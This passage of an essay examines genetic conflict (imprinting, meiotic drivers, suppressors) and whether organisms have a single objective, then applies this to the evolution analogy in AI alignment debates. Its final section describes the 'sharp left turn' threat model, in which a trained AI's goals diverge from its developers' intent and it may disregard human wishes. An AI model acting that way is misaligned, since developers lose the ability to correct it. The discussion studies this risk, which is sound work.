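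Their result makes sense for an unimprinted suppressor. Suppose the gene causes a child to give up 0.4 offspring so that a half-sibling with the same mother gains one. The child's maternal genes have a relatedness of 1/2 to the half-sibling, so they gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. An unimprinted suppressor has the average relatedness of 1/4, so it gains 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 by preventing the help. It spreads if silencing the gene reduces the child's offspring by less than that.

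A suppressor that is active only when it comes from the father would gain more, the full 0.4, because its relatedness to the half-sibling is 0. But selection on it would also favour blocking help that costs only 0.1, even though that help benefits the unimprinted genes. Imprinted suppressors can therefore overshoot the value that suits the majority of genes. Something similar seems to have happened with fetal growth, where the father's copy of *Igf2* still promotes growth and the mother's copy of *Igf2r* restrains it. The rest of the genome has not restored equal expression of the two parental copies at either gene.

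The opposing effects of maternally and paternally expressed imprinted genes may cancel and leave birth weight near the value that suits unimprinted genes, but that would be because two minorities offset each other, not because a majority suppressed either one. A majority exists on such traits only because about 99% of genes are unimprinted, a proportion that Scott and West's model takes as given.

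## Whether a compromise among genes counts as one objective

Some conflicts, such as the one between maternal and paternal genes over fetal growth, persist because no suppressor has ended them. Every fetus still ends up with some birth weight, and a defender of the single objective can argue that the whole organism is designed to reach this compromise. That is right only if some birth weight counts as the organism's own best value and evolution brings real birth weights close to it.

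### Averaging the two parental copies

The best candidate for the organism's own value comes from averaging. *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care*, a model of care by both parents, gives the inclusive fitness of each copy of a gene in a young animal whose parents will breed again. Let v_O be the number of offspring that the young animal will have, v_M the number that its mother's later young will have, and v_P the number that its father's later young will have. The maternal copy has a 1/2 chance of being in each of the mother's later young, and the paternal copy has the same chance of being in each of the father's. Their inclusive fitnesses are therefore

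maternal copy: v_O + ½v_M

paternal copy: v_O + ½v_P

and the average of the two is

v_O + ¼v_M + ¼v_P

The weight of 1/4 is the ordinary relatedness of half-siblings. A full sibling is among the later young of both parents, so its offspring appear in both terms and count for 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Averaging over the two copies therefore gives the inclusive fitness of the whole animal.

The individual's best trait value is the one that maximizes the average of the two inclusive fitnesses, which can differ from the average of the trait values at which they peak. In Kennedy and Higginson's model, the best share of the mother's resource was 2/3 for the older child's maternal gene copies and all of it for the paternal copies. The midpoint is about 83%, but the averaged inclusive fitness peaks at 80%, so the midpoint slightly overshoots the individual's best value.

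Equal weights make sense for autosomes, because each parent supplies one copy at every locus, but the choice is less obvious for the X chromosome. In the earlier example, a male's best sacrifice for his maternal half-siblings, x, was 0.25 offspring for his autosomal genes and 1 for his X-linked genes. If the X holds 4% of his genes and every gene counts equally, his average relatedness to the half-siblings is 0.26 and his best x is about 0.27. If genes count according to their influence on his behaviour, and the X has half of that influence, the average is 0.375 and the best x is about 0.56. Fromhage and Jennions's reference gene gives 0.25, because it leaves the X out. Each of these values is a reasonable compromise, and inclusive fitness theory gives no reason to treat any one of them as the male's own optimum.

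### Genes without parental marks

*Genomic imprinting and the units of adaptation* (Gardner 2014) explains why the average is more than an accounting exercise for most genes. It starts from two principles about which entities can evolve adaptations. George Williams argued that selection has to act between such entities, and John Maynard Smith added that selection within them has to be absent or negligible.

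Animals with imprinted genes meet both conditions. According to the kinship theory, imprinting evolves through differences in reproduction between individuals, and each copy of an imprinted gene still has an even chance of getting into an egg or sperm. Yet imprinting makes little sense as an adaptation of the individual, so fair inheritance is not enough to give an organism one objective.

Whether an individual's two copies of a gene conflict can depend on whether they carry information about which parent they came from. Gardner connects natural selection mathematically to the idea of a gene as an agent that maximises its inclusive fitness, and then considers what changes when a gene's activity can depend on its parent of origin. If it cannot, the gene has the same effect whether it came from the mother or the father. Selection on the gene then depends on its average result over both cases,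 so the trait value that is best for the gene is also best for the individual. The same is true of the copy on the matching chromosome. Although one copy came from the mother and the other from the father, they have nothing to conflict over without a mark of origin to act on.

An unmarked gene is much like an allele that helps females and harms males. Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, prefer to call the effect of such an allele a trade-off, because the same allele is exposed to different conditions in different bodies and selection averages over them. They reserve "conflict" for cases in which different mutations have different best values.

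Gardner concludes that suppressing "divisive information" may matter as much for the unity of an organism as suppressing selection within it. This fills a gap in the argument for the strategic reference gene, which took unimprinted genes as the standard without explaining why they share an interest. It also makes the single objective depend on most genes staying free of parental marks. The early embryo removes most of these marks, which has the effect Gardner describes, whatever the removal evolved for. But selection can still favour new imprinting, so the unity of the genome on such traits, though real, is not guaranteed.

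### Why the average need not evolve

If none of the genes affecting a trait were imprinted, selection would favour the average of the values that are best for the maternal and paternal copies. At a single imprinted gene, the copy that favours higher expression stays active while the other is silenced, and the trait settles at the best value for the active copy. In Kennedy and Higginson's tug-of-war model across several genes, the older child's share matched the average under some assumptions but not others.

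Those models assume that the trait eventually settles at some value. Rautiala and Gardner drop this assumption by adapting a model that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and the best possible organism as another point. A mutation is a random jump from the current point. It spreads if it lands closer to the best point, so the population steadily approaches that point.

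Rautiala and Gardner put two best points in the space, one for each of two groups of genes. Each new mutation arises in the first group with probability p and otherwise in the second, and it spreads only if it moves the organism closer to its own group's best point. The organism never settles, because whenever it gets close to one point, most of the mutations that can still spread lead away from that point.

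The trait often moves outside the range between the two best values. Suppose the best value for the maternal copies is 0, the best for the paternal copies is 10, and the trait is now at 4. A mutation in a maternal gene spreads if it brings the trait closer to 0, which means to a value between −4 and 4. Half of that range is below 0. A mutation in a paternal gene spreads if it brings the trait closer to 10, which means to a value between 4 and 16, and half of that range is above 10. If all mutations are equally likely, the next one to spread therefore has an even chance of taking the trait to a value that is too low or too high for both sets of copies.

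A paternal mutation might then move the trait from 4 to 15, which is 5 units from the paternal best value instead of 6. A maternal mutation might next move it to −13, which is 13 units from the maternal best value instead of 15, and another paternal mutation could move it to 32. Each mutation spreads because it brings the trait slightly closer to the best value for the mutated gene, but after all three the trait is 22 units outside the range between the two best values. Rautiala and Gardner call this "hyper-maladaptation".

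A trait outside the range between the two sides' best values does not keep moving farther away, though, because the two sides conflict less there. Rautiala and Gardner measure the intensity of conflict as the chance that the next beneficial mutation helps the genes on its own side and harms those on the other. This chance is 1 everywhere within the range. When the trait is at 15 and the two sides are equally influential, the chance is 1/2, so half of the mutations that could spread would benefit both sides.

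How often a real trait would leave the range depends on the size of mutations. If most mutations changed the trait by much less than the gap between the best values, the trait could overshoot only slightly before selection on both sides favoured bringing it back. Some mutations in imprinted genes do have large effects, such as the loss of the maternal copy of *Igf2r* in mice, but that loss usually kills the pup, so it could not spread. The model shows that conflict can push a trait beyond what suits either side, but it does not establish that this has happened to any known trait.

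### Harm to traits that no genes contest

Because mutations often affect several traits at once (pleiotropy), conflict over one trait can damage others. Suppose the animal above is at 2 on growth, and its heart valves are exactly the right width for every gene. A mutation in a paternal gene takes growth to 9 but makes the valves 6 units too wide. If a unit of error is equally harmful in either trait, the animal's distance from the paternal best point falls from 8 to √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1. The mutation spreads, although no gene gains from worse valves.

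In Fisher's original model, later mutations would gradually repair the valves. When growth has two best values, new mutations affecting it keep disturbing the valves. Rautiala and Gardner find that, in the long run, the average error in each uncontested trait is proportional to the gap between the two best values of the contested one. The total error across all traits grows roughly with the square root of their number, so an organism with nine times as many traits would be about three times as far from its best design. Wilkins had earlier shown that conflict could harm uncontested traits, but that result assumed that improving one trait necessarily worsened another, whereas in Rautiala and Gardner's model the harm arises by chance.

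Modular design, in which each mutation changes only one trait, largely removes the problem. Valves that no genes contest improve steadily until they reach their best width, and only growth continues to fluctuate, so the total error no longer rises with the number of traits. Real organisms are somewhere between the two extremes, since many genes affect several traits but few affect everything. Rautiala and Gardner did not model intermediate cases.

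These results bear on a proposal about insect colonies that one could extend to bodies. Some biologists hold that a colony is a "superorganism" only in the traits over which its members have no conflict. On this view, a colony is a superorganism in how it forages but not in how it divides food between male and female young, because workers and queens can gain from different divisions. By the same reasoning, a mouse would have a single objective for its eyesight but not for its birth weight. The proposal works well if traits can evolve independently. If they cannot, conflict over birth weight could leave the mouse with worse eyesight than any of its genes would favour.

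### A truce that selection cannot make

In the model, when mutations affect all traits at once and the two sides have equal influence, the organism's average distance from each side's best point is always more than half the gap between the two points. Both sides would therefore do better if the organism stayed at the midpoint. With two or more traits, the average distance exceeds the whole gap, so each side would do better if the organism stayed permanently at the other side's best point.

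Selection can't directly produce a truce in which both sides give up their influence, because it favors each new mutation for its immediate effect. A gene that gave up its influence would, on average, make the next step worse for its own side. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by using its influence, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

Removing parental marks would end the conflict, because genes from both parents would then have the same intermediate optimum. Philosophers and biologists call such an arrangement a veil of ignorance, after the idea that people would choose fair rules if they didn't know their own position in society. Rautiala and Gardner cite an analysis in which hiding information about kinship was as likely to reduce cooperation between relatives as to increase it. They argue that ignorance can still benefit every gene by preventing the damage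 that conflict does.

The damage is greatest when the two sides are equally influential and falls as one side gains control. Conflict involving an X chromosome with a small share of the genes should therefore disturb the body less than conflict between evenly matched maternal and paternal gene copies. Rautiala and Gardner suggest this may help explain why many imprinting disorders are so severe.

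However, their model contains only two parties and omits a much larger third one, the roughly 99% of a mammal's genes that are unimprinted. Mutations in those genes spread when they bring a trait closer to the value that is best for the individual, so they should pull birth weight back towards the average whenever it strays. How strongly they do this depends on the share of growth-affecting mutations that arise in imprinted genes. That share is probably well above 1%, since many imprinted genes affect growth, but nobody has measured it.

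### Measuring unity

If unity comes in degrees, biologists need a way to measure it. In *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, Patten describes a framework, developed with Schenkel and Ågren, in which a collection of parts counts as an individual to the extent that the parts' fitness interests are aligned. Its two measures are fitness unity, which reflects how much internal conflicts could harm the whole as a maximiser of its own fitness, and trait unity, which reflects how far apart the parts' best strategies are.

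Two earlier cases show why one measure would not be enough. The male's X-linked and autosomal genes differ fourfold in the amount of help that is best for them, so his trait unity for helping is low. The possible harm depends on how much he reproduces in other ways. If his X completely controlled his behaviour, his autosomal genes would lose the equivalent of 0.25 offspring, which is about 11% of their inclusive fitness if he would otherwise have two offspring and about 0.5% if he would otherwise have fifty.

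The fruit-fly driver SD shows the opposite pattern. For most traits, the values that benefit SD also benefit the fly's other genes, but SD kills sperm, and two copies of it usually kill the fly. The fly is therefore unified when judged by its traits, but much less so by the harm SD does.

Patten argues that strong enough conflict could undo the unity that evolved when genes came together in genomes and cells in bodies. Organisms would then be "compromises of competing sub-agents" and no longer individuals. On this view, a compromise is what remains after an organism loses its single objective. But both measures vary by degrees, so a biologist who wants a yes-or-no answer still has to choose a cut-off.

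### Four tests and one fetal mouse

Philosophers and biologists have proposed several tests of whether a collection of parts forms a single thing, and these tests concern more than one kind of unity.

Okasha holds that we can treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if its evolved traits all contribute to the same overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. Conflict within the genome can destroy this unity, because some traits then exist because they benefit some genes at the expense of others.

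The American biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism as a group of parts that cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. The definition applies to bodies and some insect colonies, and it allows for a little conflict.

Haig, whose kinship theory holds that the maternal and paternal copies of a gene can be selected for opposing effects, describes the individual as an arbiter among competing interests. An animal has to do one thing at a time, so something in it has to turn opposing pressures into a single action. On this view, the individual settles conflicts among its genes without needing a goal that they all share.

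In *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*, Stencel (2026) says that parts share a common interest if whatever raises the inclusive fitness of one also raises that of the others, though not necessarily by the same amount. In some systems the parts also cannot leave. A cat's nerve cell cannot live alone or join another cat, so it can succeed only if the cat does. Stencel calls this common interest by necessity and takes complex animals as its standard example.

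Applied to a fetal mouse whose mother mates with several males, the four tests give different verdicts.

| Test | Verdict on the fetal mouse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Okasha's unity of purpose | No single goal in fetal growth | The father's copy of *Igf2* promotes growth, and the mother's copy of *Igf2r* removes what it makes |
| Queller and Strassmann's cooperation and conflict | One organism | Its genes and cells cooperate in almost everything |
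| Haig's arbiter | One individual with several interests inside it | Opposing pressures produce one birth weight |
| Stencel's common interest | Yes for its cells, no for its genes | Its cells share the same genes, but extra growth can help the paternal copies and harm the maternal ones |

The contrast between cells and genes matches how bodies evolved. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, reviews how independent organisms combined into larger ones, such as single cells into many-celled bodies and solitary insects into colonies. Cells that descend from one cell are clones, so inclusive fitness theory gives little reason to expect conflict among them when bodies first evolved. Members of an insect family are not clones, and they had reasons for conflict from the start, for example over which female would replace the founding queen. Bourke argues that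 either transition could proceed stably only if conflict stayed in check, and that conflict remained important afterwards.

Queller and Strassmann's verdict is compatible with Okasha's because whether something is an organism and whether it has one objective are different questions. A fetal mouse is clearly an organism, but a body can be highly cooperative while a few of its traits serve opposed ends. Haig's arbiter gives the least support to a single objective, since a judge can settle a dispute over land without wanting any of it. The outcome belongs to the individual only in the sense that it happens in one body.

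### A target or a balance of forces

None of these tests distinguishes between two ways a trait can end up at the average value. In one, unimprinted genes keep it there. Selection would then act against a mutation in any of thousands of genes if it moved the trait away, so the average is a selected objective, a value that the animal looks designed to reach. In the other, two sets of imprinted genes happen to push the trait equally hard in opposite directions. Selection on neither set favours the average, so the average is not an objective.

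A compromise among genes can differ from a single objective by being wasteful. In Kennedy and Higginson's model, a tug-of-war can end at the average of what the two sides favor and still damage the body. The fetal mouse is also wasteful, because it makes both a growth factor and a receptor that removes it. Opposed controls do not prove conflict, because bodies also use them for ordinary regulation, as when insulin lowers blood sugar and glucagon raises it. But ordinary regulation does not explain why the growth factor is made from the father's copy of its gene and the receptor from the mother's.

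For fetal growth, the evidence therefore points to a balance between opposing forces, and the resulting growth may or may not be close to the value that suits the unimprinted genes. For traits such as eyesight, where the best value is the same for both parental copies, selection on nearly all of the individual's genes favors the value that is best for the individual, except to the extent that conflict over other traits affects these traits through pleiotropy.

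## Whether the objective is still simple once genes disagree

A mouse may have no single selected objective for its birth weight, since the genes from its mother and the genes from its father can benefit from different weights. Each set of genes could still have an objective that is simple to state. The argument about AI assumes that evolution's objective was both simple and single, and conflict between genes could undermine one without the other.

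Chess players have opposed aims, but "each player tries to checkmate the other's king" describes both. A single objective can also be complicated. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, gives the example of assigning people to jobs so that the total match is as good as possible. This objective has only one quantity to maximise, but with 100 people and 100 jobs, stating it exactly usually takes a table of 10,000 numbers, one for each pairing.

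### The shortest exact statement

The description length of something is the length of its shortest exact description. "A hundred ones" fully describes a row of a hundred ones, but the results of a hundred coin tosses usually have no exact description much shorter than the whole list. The exact length depends on the language used for the description.

*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. The choice of programming language has a limited effect on this length. According to a theorem in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the shortest LISP and Python programs for the same output differ in length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the output is. This is because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other, which always has the same length.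 A fixed difference can matter a great deal for short statements but hardly matters for very long ones.

The comparison below is an illustration, not a published calculation, and uses English words in place of computer code. The candidates are a rule for genes, a rule for whole organisms, and the compromise that evolves.

### Five sentences and six kinds of gene

Five sentences state the rule for genes, together with the ordinary rules of human inheritance:

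1. Selection on each gene favours the trait values that leave the most copies of it.
2. Each parent passes a child one of its two copies of each autosomal gene at random.
3. A mother does the same with her X chromosomes.
4. A father passes his X to every daughter and his Y to every son.
5. Mitochondria come from the mother.

The first sentence puts Gardner and Ubeda's formula for a gene's inclusive fitness into words. Sentences 2 to 4 match the rules that *Recursive Algorithms for Modeling Genomic Ancestral Origins in a Fixed Pedigree* uses to trace genes through family trees. The fifth matches the treatment of mitochondria in *Heritability of Cardiovascular and Personality Traits in 6,148 Sardinians*, where two relatives share them if and only if a line of mothers connects the two.

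The table covers a man and a half-sister who shares only his mother. Assuming no inbreeding, it gives the separate chances that she, his daughter and his son carry a copy of a gene he has. The last column shows how many of his own children he could lose, for each extra child she has because of his help, before the gene stops gaining.

| Gene in the man | Maternal half-sister | Daughter | Son | Break-even loss of his own children |
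|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autosomal, parent of origin unknown | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Autosomal, from his mother | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Autosomal, from his father | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X chromosome | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Y chromosome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mitochondrial | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any number |

The first row applies to unimprinted genes and the next two to imprinted ones.

Every entry follows from the five sentences. By sentence 2, his relatedness to his half-sister is 1/4 for an autosomal gene of unknown origin, 1/2 if the gene came from their mother, and 0 if it came from his father. By sentence 3, it is 1/2 for his X. It is 0 for his Y, which came from a man who is not her father, and 1 for his mitochondria, which they both inherited from their mother.

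The last column applies Hamilton's rule to each kind of gene. A man's mitochondrial genes lose nothing however many children he gives up, because he would not have passed them on anyway.

The six kinds of gene have four different break-even points for helping a half-sister, so conflict increases the number of objectives. But it adds little to their description length, because they all follow from the same five sentences. Adding a column for an uncle or a second cousin might reveal more conflicts without requiring a sixth sentence.

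### The rule for whole organisms

Inheritance is fair when each parent passes a child one of its two copies of each autosomal gene at random. Selection then favours the trait values that maximise an organism's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is the chance that a relative has a copy of a given autosomal gene.

These sentences have 54 words, and the five for genes have 59. The organism's rule is shorter because it leaves out sex chromosomes and mitochondria, but it needs a definition of relatedness. The gene's rule doesn't, because it counts copies directly. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that a gene-level model of evolution needs no additional parameters for individuals.

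The two rules are about equally simple on this measure, because a difference of five words is too small to matter. A better writer could shorten either statement, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that the theorem about languages is of little help with small amounts of data.

Both are short partly because they leave out so much, such as how many eggs a bird should lay, which also depends on food, predators and the length of the season. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* suggests that one could "unroll" inclusive fitness into a "humongous environment-dependent strategy" that lists what to do in each environment.

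The length of such a strategy depends on the environment. Dingle argues in *Fitness, Optima, and Simplicity* that a few equations can often state physical requirements, such as a plant's need to stand up and catch light, and that the best shapes for meeting them tend to be simple. But fitness that takes in the whole environment may be a very complicated function. For example, some RNA molecules work by fitting a particular other molecule, so their best shape can be as irregular as that molecule. The environment would add this length even if no genes were in conflict, and it adds about as much to the gene's rule as to the organism's.

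### Stating which gene wins

For a given environment and family structure, the organism's rule usually gives one value for a trait, while the gene's rule can give several and does not determine which one applies.

In the earlier example of a male who can help his maternal half-siblings, the best sacrifice was 0.25 offspring for his autosomal genes and 1 for his X-linked genes. If the outcome is 0.56, an exact description has to include that number or something that determines it. There are 76 values from 0.25 to 1.00 at two decimal places, and seven yes-or-no questions can identify any one of them. Each answer is one bit, so this conflict adds at most seven bits to the description.

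Dingle gives a general limit on the description length of any option, good or bad:

K(option) ≤ K(set of options) + K(objective) + K(rank) + constant

K stands for description length, and the rank is the option's place in a list from best to worst. The best option has rank 1, which takes almost no space to write. Suppose the options are all rows of 100 digits, each a one or a zero, and the objective is to have as many ones as possible. The best row is all ones, which has a short description. A row from the middle of the list may take about 100 bits to describe, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ rows to choose from.

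Similarly, a trait that conflict has moved away from the organism's best value usually takes longer to describe. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the description's length, so a trait that is bad for the organism may still have a short description of some other kind.

Suppose, for illustration, that genes contest 1,000 traits and each outcome takes seven bits to state, so that listing the outcomes takes 7,000 bits. The five sentences for genes have 310 characters, which is about 2,500 bits at eight bits per character. The list would grow with every contested trait, while the five sentences would stay the same length. Changing the language would not alter this, because it changes each length by at most a fixed amount.

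Some entries might also need repeated revision. In Rautiala and Gardner's model, a trait with two opposed best values never settles, so its exact value depends on which mutations have spread so far.

The closest published argument is Cosmides and Tooby's view that conflict among genes gives evolution an "unstable, interactive, and historical character", although they did not measure description length.

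### Same rules, different histories

Closely related species offer a test of this argument, because they share the same rules of inheritance. *Drosophila simulans* and its two nearest relatives, *D. mauritiana* and *D. sechellia*, diverged about 250,000 years ago. Presgraves and colleagues report that their X chromosomes contain 5, 12 and 12 genes respectively that resemble *Dox*, the gene that kills Y-bearing sperm. Species outside the group have none. Each of the three species also has two autosomal genes for RNA that seems to silence *Dox*-like genes, but the RNAs match different *Dox*-like genes in each species. A biologist could use the same rule for genes in all three species, but would need a separate list of distorters and suppressors for each.

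The rule for genes doesn't predict whether a suppressor will appear. A suppressor evolved against *Dox*, but Price and colleagues found no evidence of one against SR, the driving X chromosome of *D. pseudoobscura*.

The effect of a single driver can depend on the history of the genome around it. Geneticists crossed American females that carried SR with males of the Bogotá subspecies from Colombia. Edvalson and Larracuente (2025), in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, report that the hybrid sons produced distorted sex ratios, so the Bogotá flies seem to have no dominant suppressor. When the geneticists bred SR into an otherwise Bogotá genome, most of the sons were sterile. One proposed explanation is that American flies evolved a suppressor during an earlier round of conflict and still have it, while Bogotá flies never evolved one. Without the suppressor, SR might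 kill all the sperm, including those that carry SR. Nobody has yet found the genes responsible.

Conflict between drivers can lengthen the list even if no suppressors evolve. Strains of fission yeast differ in how many *wtf* drivers they have, and some copies make only the antidote and so act as suppressors. Edvalson and Larracuente describe a model by López Hernández and colleagues in which competition between drivers can be enough for selection to favour new versions of a driver.

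The rules of inheritance also need an addition for each active driver. For the mouse *t* haplotype, for example, it would be that males with one copy pass it to about 90% of their young.

### What shortens the list

Some rules predict the winners, which shortens the list. The "loudest voice prevails" principle does this for imprinted genes. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* applies it to belligerence and bravery in societies where women move between groups more than men do. People there are more closely related to their group through their fathers than through their mothers, so their paternal gene copies gain from higher levels of both traits. The father's copy should therefore be the active one in genes that promote belligerence, and the mother's copy in genes that inhibit it. These are predictions rather than observations, but if they are right, one principle can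 replace many separate entries.

The principle doesn't determine the outcome for traits that several imprinted genes affect, such as birth weight. It also doesn't predict which genes are imprinted, so an exact description would still have to list the hundred or so imprinted human genes.

Suppression can shorten the list much more. If Scott and West are right that it leaves only small distortions, most traits are close to the value that is best for the organism, so a single entry can cover them and only the exceptions need their own.

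Suppose that 4% of the genome gains from distorting each of the 1,000 contested traits, which was Scott and West's estimate for women's X chromosomes and mitochondria. If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per locus, each trait is distorted about 4.2% of the time (0.04/0.96), so about 42 traits are distorted at any moment. Identifying one trait out of 1,000 takes ten bits and giving its value takes seven more. Describing the exceptions therefore takes about 700 bits, instead of the 7,000 needed to give a value for every trait.

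If suppressors arise ten times less often than distorters, about 420 traits are distorted at any moment. Listing these exceptions then takes about 7,100 bits, so the list of exceptions is no shorter than the full list. Biologists have not measured the two rates across a genome.

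## What genetic conflict does to the argument from evolution about AI

Conflict among genes makes the results of evolution take longer to describe, but it hardly lengthens the rule that produces them. This matters for the argument about AI because Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on the rule being simple. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which gives reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, he observed that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness. He concluded that training a mind even on a "very exact, very simple loss function" does not make it want what the function measures.

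Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its goals by hand. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, score its output with a loss function, which gives better output a lower score, and use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the numbers in whatever direction lowers the score. Several different goals could lead a model to behave well during training, and Yudkowsky worries that it will end up with one the developers did not intend.

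### How Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument

As early as 2007, Yudkowsky asked in *Thou Art Godshatter* why evolution gave humans any motive other than inclusive fitness. Part of the reason, he noted, is that no brain had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned the idea into a forecast in a 2022 essay. Both sides of the debate *Are humans misaligned with evolution* start from that essay. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have understood how either affected their fitness. Their descendants became able to understand this, but they still did not eat and mate for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares expects AI to go the same way, with its abilities extending abruptly to new situations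 while the good behaviour that training produced does not. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares summarizes the book's evolutionary argument, again using the human taste for sweet and fatty food. According to this argument, a slight difference between what developers want and what a model does may be harmless while the model is weak and become very large once it is capable. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers resemble natural selection, not engineers designing a machine for a purpose. They also expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods without a parallel in biology.

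The 2022 version of the argument, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, relies more on biology and treats fitness as an easy objective to instil. Soares (2022) calls human values much more complex and fragile than fitness, so if evolution failed to instil a simple objective in human minds, instilling a complicated one should be harder. Genetic conflict leaves this comparison mostly intact, because evolution's rule is simple with or without such conflict. It weakens the assumption that evolution had one objective more, but how much that matters depends on whether the argument requires a single objective.

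### Fitness as a measure of selection

In 2023 Kaj Sotala objected that inclusive fitness was never evolution's target. On his account, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" allele, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. All of the first group breed, along with three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 light alleles leave 5,400 copies, or 45 each, while the 80 dark alleles leave 2,600, or 32.5 each. These averages are the fitnesses of the two alleles. The breeder was aiming at light moths, and the fitnesses measure how strongly the breeder selected for them, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at high fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds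 do the selecting. The paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* defends a similar interpretation of four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness.

The traits that selection favours also keep changing. In England, dark moths became common when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a poison together with its antidote. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, and selection favours losing it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, after which making the poison is an advantage again. Sotala contrasts this with training an AI to classify pictures, where the criterion stays the same throughout.

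Sotala also doubts that humans have strayed far from what selection favoured in them. He argues that contraception is a poor example of this, because people have always limited their families. He quotes an anthropologist's book reporting that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia. Foragers tend to want few children because children are a burden to them, while farmers want more because children can work. In a 2022 study, only 22% of people polled neither had nor wanted children. In Sotala's view, selection gave humans many desires and a way of weighing them, and both still operate. He tentatively infers that a model trained on one constant criterion might keep to it better than humans have kept to theirs.

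None of this depends on conflict between genes, since every gene in a moth can gain from the same colour. But conflict is a better example of an incoherent objective than the moths are, because one rule, "match the trees", covers both light and dark moths. Another commenter on Sotala's post makes the same point about animals that move from a cold place to a warm one, saying that selection has favoured "long fur if cold, otherwise short" all along. No such rule gives a single best birth weight for a mouse whose maternal and paternal gene copies conflict, because both copies are in the same mouse at the same time.

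### The weak and the strong version

The best reply to Sotala came from Leo Gao, an AI researcher who comments as leogao. He agreed with most of the biology and called "fitness is the objective" sloppy shorthand, but denied that much followed from this. He argued that a changing target is normal in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For example, while AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, practised against weak opponents, training might have favoured a tactic that stopped working when the opponents learned to defend against it.

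Gao also thought the moth breeder was a misleading comparison. The breeder picks a colour and then breeds moths of that colour. In the wild, dark moths become common because they survive and reproduce better in their surroundings. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer than any colour to what selection optimises.

Gao's point needs a small correction, because some traits, such as pollen sterility in plants, spread while reducing the reproduction of the organisms that have them. It still holds if we replace "survival and reproduction" with "leaving copies of the gene". What selection optimises is then no more random than before, but it differs from gene to gene.

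In response, Sotala separates two arguments that he thinks people often confuse. The weak version holds that a motive keeps operating after its consequences change, so a goal that training instils in one setting may not serve the trainer's purpose in another. He accepts this. The strong version holds that humans now behave in ways completely divorced from what evolution selected them for, so developers should expect an AI to depart from its training goal almost beyond recognition. He argues that only the strong version requires evolution to have consistently optimised for "a single coherent thing". If it did not, human motives could be as they are because evolution had no consistent target, and they would not be evidence of a sharp turn away from one.

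Gao answered that the weak version was the whole argument and was enough. Some drives, such as the drive to blink, are barely distinct from the behaviour they produce. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to reason out what to do. For most of history nobody could set out to eradicate a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people with the same drives built international institutions, manufactured vaccines and eliminated smallpox. An AI's behaviour could change as suddenly without any change in its goals, even if its training had no single explicit objective.

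Sotala replied that our ancestors would have understood and cheered the eradication of smallpox, because they had always hated disease. Likewise, we can still follow the motives of characters in Homer. If an AI's goals carried over into new situations in this way, people would generally be pleased with the result.

He is probably right about the ancestors, but their approval is the wrong test. In the analogy, the AI's developers correspond to natural selection, and they worry that the AI will do something other than what they selected it for. The equivalent question is how far human behaviour has moved from what selection favoured, whether or not a Bronze Age warrior would recognise it. Answering that requires a baseline, and where genes conflict there is more than one possible baseline.

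Soares had answered a related objection the year before. He granted that evolution is not coherent enough to want anything, so nobody can say whether it "wanted" humans to have many descendants or many copies of their DNA. This did not reassure him, because an AI might regard human wishes as equally incoherent and ignore them. A commenter on *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* illustrates the ambiguity with a case in which people's descendants replace DNA with some other material. The history of selection would be consistent with judging that they had failed or that they had succeeded. Soares's reply shows that an objective's incoherence offers no protection against a mind that departs from it, but it leaves open how far humans have departed, which the strong version needs to establish.

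### Gene drives and the measure of success

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, published in 2023 by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, also prompted debate about what evolution should count. Cannell measured success by the number of copies of human genes, and on that measure humans have scored more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. He argued that if large brains usually worked against reproduction, the fossil record should contain clever species that died out as soon as they became clever. In his view, individuals who use condoms are irrelevant because only the total matters.

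A commenter, TekhneMakre, objected that Cannell had used the wrong measure. Selection favours a gene that increases its share of the gene pool, whatever happens to its total number of copies. Humans pass up opportunities to increase the shares of their own genes, often knowingly.

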